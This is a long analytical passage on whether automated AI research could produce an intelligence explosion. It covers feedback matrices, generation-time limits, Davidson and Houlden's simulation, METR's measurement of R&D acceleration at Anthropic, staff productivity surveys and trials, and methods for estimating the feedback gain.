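### Loops through chips and money

Better AI can also help to design chips and earn the money to buy them, which would relieve the shortage of experiments. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of technologies in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, state that the dominant eigenvalue of the feedback matrix must be above one for acceleration to sustain itself. Epidemiologists apply the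 same test to a next-generation matrix, though its entries mean something different.

Each entry is the percentage by which one thing is added faster when the stock of another rises by 1 per cent. With made-up numbers for software and chips, the matrix might look like this:

| | 1% better software | 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improving software | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Rate of adding chips | 0.3% | 0.6% |

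Neither software nor chips would accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below one. Together they do, since the dominant eigenvalue is

0.7 + √(0.1² + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

Suppose software improves by 10 per cent and the stock of chips grows by 6 per cent. Software improvements then arrive 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 11 per cent faster, and companies add chips 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6 per cent faster. Both kinds of additions speed up by a larger percentage than the stock they add to has grown, so both growth rates rise.

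When software is the only loop, the matrix has a single entry, 1 − β + λ·a, which equals Ord's exponent when a is one. Like that exponent, the entry crosses one at the same point as a·r, but the two values usually differ. An eigenvalue of 1.1 also doesn't mean that each generation of AI improves 1.1 times as much as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the eigenvalue condition as three terms whose sum must exceed one. The first is a·r, the second represents AI revenue that pays for training compute and data, and the third represents revenue that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. If a·r were 0.6, as their rough figures imply, the two revenue terms would have to add up to more than 0.4. The condition assumes that investment in chips and data rises in proportion to output.

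An acceleration that needed these loops would not be a software intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips would be growing. It would probably also be slower, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can deploy better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They also report that in Davidson and colleagues' model, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. Nobody yet has data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow research.

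## Generation time, limits and the shape of runaway growth

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, an r above one would make progress speed up. How sharply and for how long it sped up would also depend on how quickly one round of improvement can follow another and how much better software can get.

### Three shapes of runaway growth

Runaway growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time, as in the early spread of an epidemic. It is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at a particular date.

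In the Jones equation with full automation, any r above one produces hyperbolic growth, which heads to infinity at a finite time, called a singularity. Davidson and colleagues simulated their network of technologies with full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

Ord shows that accelerating growth need not have an asymptote. Suppose that software improves at a speed v(A), which depends on how good it already is. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/v(A), and the whole climb from a starting level A₀ takes

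∫ dA/v(A), from A₀ to infinity.

The curve has an asymptote only if this integral is finite. The table shows the results of this test for three speeds, each starting from A = 2 and scaled so that the first doubling takes a year.

| | Speed proportional to A | Speed proportional to A·log A | Speed proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| Third doubling | 12 months | 5 months | 3 months |
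| Fourth doubling | 12 months | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |
| First 10 doublings | 10 years | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| First 1,000 doublings | 1,000 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | 2 years |

When A's growth rate is proportional to A·log A, doublings keep getting shorter, but their total length has no upper limit. A grows as a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord suggests that this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. He concedes that the case is narrow, since some duplicated work or slightly harder ideas would end it.

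Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely good. A growth model must stop describing reality by the date of its asymptote. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Even if the equation were right, chance would make the date uncertain. Li and colleagues modelled improvements as arriving at random, using values for which the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. The middle 90 per cent of dates run from 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement makes software 1 per cent better, and from 9.7 to 31.9 months if each one doubles it.

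Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that fails once in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks per failure. If it stops failing, that number becomes infinite, though the system may still be unable to do anything harder. Ord warns that METR's time horizons could behave similarly.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out an asymptote

The equations above assume that every improvement helps research immediately. In practice, a model has to exist before it can help build the next one. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of models can appear before any given date. Each is a finite improvement on the last, so growth has no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are.

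Growth has an asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they help to design. Each new generation of chips doubles the researchers' speed and so halves the time to the next. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

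The table compares these timings with a fixed generation time of two years. The models with the fixed time improve 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold, while the others gain a single point each.

| Model | Fixed time: year | Fixed time: level | Shrinking time: year | Shrinking time: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1st | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 | 1 million | 3.5 | 4 |
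| 4th | 8 | 10 billion | 3.75 | 5 |
| 10th | 20 | 10⁵⁵ | 3.996 | 11 |

By year 4 the slowly improving models have passed every finite level, while the others have reached only 1,000.

The generation time also has to shrink fast enough for growth to reach an asymptote. If successive models took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first thousand would take about seven and a half years and the first million about fourteen. The total time would keep growing without limit, so there would be no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the level to keep rising without limit.

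Shrinking doubling times are weak evidence of an approaching asymptote, because the average time per doubling also falls towards zero in the fixed-time columns, where models still arrive every two years. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

Li and colleagues got the same result by adding a delay to the Jones equation, so that an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed time. The asymptote then disappears for any value of r, but growth can still be extremely fast. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a millionfold improvement becomes a trillionfold one 6.4 months later. Li and colleagues chose these values as an illustration, not as a forecast. Their proof assumes that all of the feedback passes through the delay.

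### What sets the generation time in AI

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, lists the time each generation takes among the conditions for sustained acceleration. That time varies between loops. According to Ord, an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, while better methods for a model's main training take months and a replacement for the machines that print today's chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else improves, because each affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

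A new model needs experiments to find improvements, a training run, evaluation and deployment. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* put the training run for a leading model at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years, so most of the generation time went to other work. Automated researchers could shorten much of that work, which would make training a larger share of the total.

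Forethought argues that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a model, the company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. Forethought roughly estimates that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the training run, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two, so the fastest explosions slow down the most.

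Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model, which starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. This model gives much longer delays. The table shows how many months pass in the model before it reaches infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
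| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The spreadsheet gives longer delays because it starts with fast progress and long training runs, whereas the 20 per cent estimate assumes that companies have already been shortening their runs as progress sped up. Which applies depends on whether full automation arrives suddenly or gradually. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds or cheaper ways to run an existing model, need no new training run and could avoid part of the delay.

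Both calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter. That requires spreading each run over more and more chips at once, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if runs can't be spread this way. Ord considers it very unlikely that any generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives two main reasons why training data could also slow each round. Companies can now buy demonstrations from human experts, but an AI system better than the experts would have to produce its own. Today's models also learned current research methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no such material would exist for methods that AI had just invented. Forethought argues that both problems would make each round harder by roughly the same proportion,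 so each round could still be shorter than the one before.

That conclusion depends on the delay being proportional. If every step in Solomonoff's example took 50 per cent longer, the steps would last three years, then one and a half, then nine months, and the asymptote would move from year 4 to year 6. If safety testing instead added a fixed three months to every generation, the generation time could never fall below three months, so there would be no asymptote and growth would settle at about four doublings a year.

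Improvements that depend on scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues measured, could prevent acceleration. Forethought suggests that progress might be only half as fast with training compute held constant, which would halve the central estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.6.

### From acceleration to a plateau

Ord expects an explosion with a minimum generation time to go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster pace, and finally levels off as improvements run out.

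AI progress might level off well before it reached the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible AI design, and the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge. Ord adds that progress could stall even earlier because of flaws in the AI system that started it. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

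A Forethought simulation by Davidson and Houlden, published in August 2025, estimates how much progress there might be before software reaches its limits. It starts when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risks.

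Davidson and Houlden assume that this workforce would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They draw partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers imply a speed-up of about 10 times when they estimated the total and 28 times when they estimated each source of gains separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

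They estimate that the limits of software are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. The first part of this distance is the gap between AI and human learning. They assume that training the AI takes 10²⁸ calculations and estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. The difference is four orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of two to six.

The second part is how far learning could improve beyond the brain. For example, they guess that better teaching material could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient. They also guess that the brain learns from too little data for its size, and that correcting this might add another factor of 10 to 100,000. Together, all such guesses add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the upper end to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some gains might overlap. By comparison, the compute needed to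 match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is just under three orders of magnitude.

The effective compute used to train AI had been growing about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat the distance as 6 to 16 years of ordinary progress. They attribute half of that progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a simpler calculation that uses only their range for the initial speed-up and assumes that the pace then stays constant.

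| Progress | Time taken | Chance in the simulation | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | One year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth | One year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth | Four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth | Four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the simulation gives almost the same odds as a model with no acceleration. Some runs speed up and others slow down, so the guess about the initial speed-up largely determines the result. Acceleration matters much more for short bursts of progress. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-pace progress every year, with many of the dangers of an explosion.

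Allowing for retraining changed the one-year results by no more than two percentage points. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17 to 32 per cent. Davidson and Houlden think the chance rises because they also used higher returns and more distant limits in that version.

### How far growth goes after r passes one

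In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. Progress therefore starts to slow when r falls below one, long before improvement stops. This table shows how much more efficient training becomes before that happens.

| Starting value of r | Limit 6 orders of magnitude away | Limit 16 orders of magnitude away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No acceleration | No acceleration |
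| 1.05 | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 1.2 | 10-fold | 460-fold |
| 2.4 | 3,200-fold | 2 billion-fold |

An r just above one could therefore produce only a very brief explosion, much as an epidemic with an R₀ of 1.1 ends after infecting under a fifth of people. With all of Davidson and Houlden's inputs at their central values, software progress speeds up only from eight times its 2020–2024 pace to nine or ten times before slowing. They warn that r might instead fall much sooner, or stay high until software is close to its limits.

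Critics object that the simulation looks more rigorous than its inputs justify. They ask why better teaching material could make learning 300 times as efficient but not 3,000 or 3 million times. The known laws of physics barely constrain this number.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing it out lets other people replace his guesses with their own. He had asked people with relevant expertise how large each gain might be, and he agreed that the true uncertainty about the limits is wider than the simulation's range. The paper uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" and advises readers not to trust the exact numbers.

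Davidson also reran the simulation after raising the top of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. The more dramatic forecasts therefore depend most on this input, which has the least evidence behind it.

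## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Davidson and Houlden had to guess how much automated researchers would speed up software progress. By late 2026, AI companies had used AI in their own research long enough for an outside group to try to measure the effect. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program or a language model can grade.

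### The capability index

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The data include models that Anthropic never released. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR could place these on the same timeline as the released models by using the day each model became available to most employees. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone are also consistent with a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos Preview and improvement at the old pace otherwise. A single good invention could cause such a jump, whereas stronger feedback should keep progress faster for longer. Adding the newest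 internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or method. Capability has no natural unit, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

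Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. METR said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and its team was not unanimous about the estimate of two.

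Even so, the result was higher than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### AI's share of the speed-up

A company can also make faster progress by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

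New kinds of model are another possible cause. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in public data to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so they don't easily explain why Anthropic sped up again a year later, but a similar invention since then could explain it.

METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

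Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, as well as the estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that outside researchers would need to estimate r and the loop share a. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." METR also worked only from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

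### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

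Anthropic's estimates moved towards this threshold during 2026. In April it described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling. In the risk report it published in August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." By then, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), its model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and systems.

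The private version of the August report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR used one of the leading indicators in that version to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". Chan and Huamani report METR's overall view that the public version understated the acceleration.

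METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already met it. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below two.

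### Activity and progress at OpenAI

OpenAI published measurements of its own research in September and November. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and often using several coding agents at once. But the company expected overall progress to speed up less than these measures suggested, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

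OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), divides its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much staff use agents and what that use costs compared with human labour. The cost comparison could help estimate *a*, and it is close to a figure that Cunningham and colleagues asked AI companies to publish. The outputs are lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's version of the Epoch AI index.

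Only the index measures how good the models are. Researchers produce code and experiments, but these are inputs to a better model. A team that doubles its number of experiments but halves its success rate makes no more discoveries than before. Growth in agent use is an even less direct measure of progress, because it may partly reflect lower prices or larger budgets.

OpenAI also found that the agents' abilities were very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. The researchers who used coding agents most spent up to $23,000 a day on them.

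### How reliable staff estimates are

Staff reports give much larger numbers than the capability index does. In a March 2026 survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had quadrupled their output. In informal Slack polls in October, in which people voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

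METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, from the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. The company would have to value its AI assistance as much as having technical staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely.

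People can work much faster without producing much more of value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. According to Angels Den, the median answer was that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason is that people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them quick. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but might never have made the chart without AI. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may over-represent those most interested in AI tools.

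METR used records of seven of its own employees' work with coding agents to estimate that the same tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand (METR, 2026). It regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose to use agents where they help most.

### METR's randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

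The slowdown result is out of date because the tools were much weaker. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still a reason for caution, although Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with AI than those developers had.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results pointed towards a speed-up (METR, 2026).

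| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR also considers them unreliable, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably underestimates the benefit. Lower pay may also have discouraged people from taking part,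 and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time.

### From lines of code to faster research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started from the amount of code people produce to avoid relying on surveys or trials. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity and not quality.

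Kwa (2026) estimates how much extra research the code could represent. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8, in the Cobb–Douglas case. The factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when code and other work can replace each other more or less easily, with elasticities from 0.5 to 2.

The answer is so stable because Kwa starts from the amount of code people wrote. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will move time from coding to that other work. To write eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding far more than eight times as fast, and the time they save goes into the rest of their research.

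The estimate falls if AI helps less with important code, or if it writes more lines than necessary. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for both effects gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but he notes that some colleagues disagree.

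Research also needs chips, so even a precise figure for researchers' productivity gain would not give the speed-up in research. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 when computing power is fixed. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes a 3.5-fold gain. The 12-fold gain from the Slack polls would make research 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate for the improvement in models.

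### Cotra's inference from progress to labour

Ajeya Cotra argues that the 12-fold figure could be about right. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She works backwards from the doubling in progress to how much faster researchers must be working.

A new model's capability depends on training compute and software quality. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if software used to provide half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra estimates a software speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

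She then converts the software speed-up into a gain in labour. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. A gain in labour here means that the existing researchers do everything faster, since hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. The result depends heavily on how much weight labour gets.

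| Weight on labour | Labour needed for software progress 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 1/3 (Ho and Whitfill) | 8 times | 27 times |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more labour to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate for today to about tenfold, and notes that this is surprisingly close to the Slack poll results.

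The match is weaker support than it looks, because the polls are loose evidence and the method could have matched almost any answer between 4 and 30. But the argument explains how a researcher could honestly feel many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her tenfold figure also supports a less dramatic reading, because if ten times the labour only doubles progress, each doubling of labour makes progress just 23 per cent faster. For the acceleration to compound, every improvement in AI would have to add a great deal of labour. Improvements may be doing this, but most of the evidence that could show how much labour they add has been redacted.

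### Naam's case for a weak loop

The writer Ramez Naam argued the opposite in September, before METR published its assessment. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the feedback factor f, then f is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback speeds up progress by at most 25 per cent.

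Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive numbers about AI use translate into much smaller gains in progress. He also emphasises that ideas get harder to find, so AI companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra uses the same effect in the last step of her argument to show how much AI must already be contributing, whereas Naam uses it to show how much of that contribution only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

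METR's results count against two parts of his case. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR did not find runaway growth either, but it did find that one leading company had sped up substantially. His f of 0.2 is also hard to reconcile with a doubling of the pace. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace 1.8 times, whereas an f of 0.2 could raise it only 1.25 times. The two would roughly agree only at the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times.

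Naam could reply that much of the speed-up is a one-time gain from better tools. In the Jones equation, a sudden increase in research input speeds up progress at first, but the effect fades as ideas become harder to find. Software ends up better than it would have been, but its pace of improvement returns to what it was. Naam says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

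### Why one doubling fits two futures

Even if feedback from AI explains the whole speed-up, a single doubling is not enough to determine whether f is above one. The example below, derived here from the Jones equation, shows why.

Suppose that software was improving at a steady rate g₀, thanks to growth in staff and chips, and that AI contributed nothing. Then the loop closed in one step, so that from that moment each improvement in software also added to research input. The loop share a and the returns r stay constant afterwards, and f = a·r as before. Growth in research input now pushes the growth rate g up, while harder ideas pull it down. The yearly proportional change in g is

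β × [g₀ − (1 − f)·g].

Solving this for the pace after t years gives

g/g₀ = 1/[1 − f(1 − exp(−βg₀t))].

The result depends on f and on the product βg₀, which describes how quickly ideas were getting harder to find. If research input had stopped growing, progress after a year would have slowed to 1/(1 + βg₀) of its original pace, which is 40 per cent if βg₀ is 1.5 a year and 68 per cent if it is 0.46.

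Both values can produce a doubling after one year. In the first case f is 0.64, and in the second it is 1.36.

| Years after the loop closed | Pace if f = 0.64 and βg₀ = 1.5 | Pace if f = 1.36 and βg₀ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 2 | 2.6 times | 5.5 times |
| 2.5 | 2.7 times | 14 times |
| Eventually | 2.8 times | Infinite after 2.9 years |

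The bounded case is slightly ahead during the first year. When ideas get harder quickly, progress adjusts quickly to a change in feedback, so a doubling after a year is already most of the total effect. When ideas get harder slowly, the same doubling is only an early part of it. A doubling after one year implies an f below one if βg₀ is above 0.69, and runaway if βg₀ is below 0.69.

Existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for runaway. Combining Chan and colleagues' average β of 1.01 with Tadepalli's growth rate of 0.92 a year gives a βg₀ of 0.93 and an f of 0.83, which is below the threshold. Halving β, which would also bring Chan and colleagues' estimate of λ down to a believable level, lowers βg₀ to 0.46 and produces runaway. The result also depends on the size of the speed-up.

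| Pace after one year | f if βg₀ = 1.5 | f if βg₀ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 3 times | 0.86 | 1.81 |

Across the range that METR said would not surprise it, f could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.81.

The model simplifies by assuming that the capability index tracks software growth and that improvements help research immediately. If they helped only after a delay, the pace could not become infinite. The model also uses two as the pace at the end of the year, whereas METR's 1.9 is an average since October 2025. The average pace in the two cases would be only 1.5 and 1.4, so matching METR's figure exactly would require stronger feedback or faster adjustment in both.

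The runaway case is harder to believe for now because people still do much of the research at AI companies. If a is one-half, an f of 1.36 requires an r of 2.7, which is higher than almost all published central estimates. An f of 0.64 requires an r of only about 1.3. But a will probably rise as AI takes over more of the work. With r at 1.3, f would reach one when a reached about 0.8.

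## Which estimation methods carry over to AI progress

If the pace of progress at one company doubles, the feedback gain f could still be above or below one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have better ways to estimate feedback than watching a single speed-up, but each method depends on an assumption about the system, and several of these assumptions don't hold for AI research.

### Adding up the parts

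To add up feedbacks, a researcher needs a complete list of them. Climate scientists can check their list because every feedback must change either the sunlight the planet absorbs or the heat it emits, and satellites measure both. If the list left out a large feedback, the sum would eventually differ from the satellite measurements. Nobody has a comparable way to check a list of the feedbacks in AI research.

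Cunningham and colleagues calculated a rough f of 0.6 by multiplying three numbers. They set r at 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research input both triple each year. They estimate that a model gains 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index each time its software becomes 2.7 times as efficient. They also estimate that research productivity rises 9 per cent per point, because Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain while Claude models rose 16 points.

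They regard the fourfold gain as very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2. Estimates of software progress range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. This table shows the results of their formula with these alternative values.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | f if software improves 3-fold a year | f if it improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
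| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.2 |

Published estimates of just two inputs therefore vary enough to move f from far below one to above it. The 6.5 is also uncertain. It comes from how the index rises with training compute, so it assumes that better software helps a model as much as more compute does. That assumption fails if some inventions help only at larger scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop improving models until the company also trains with more compute.

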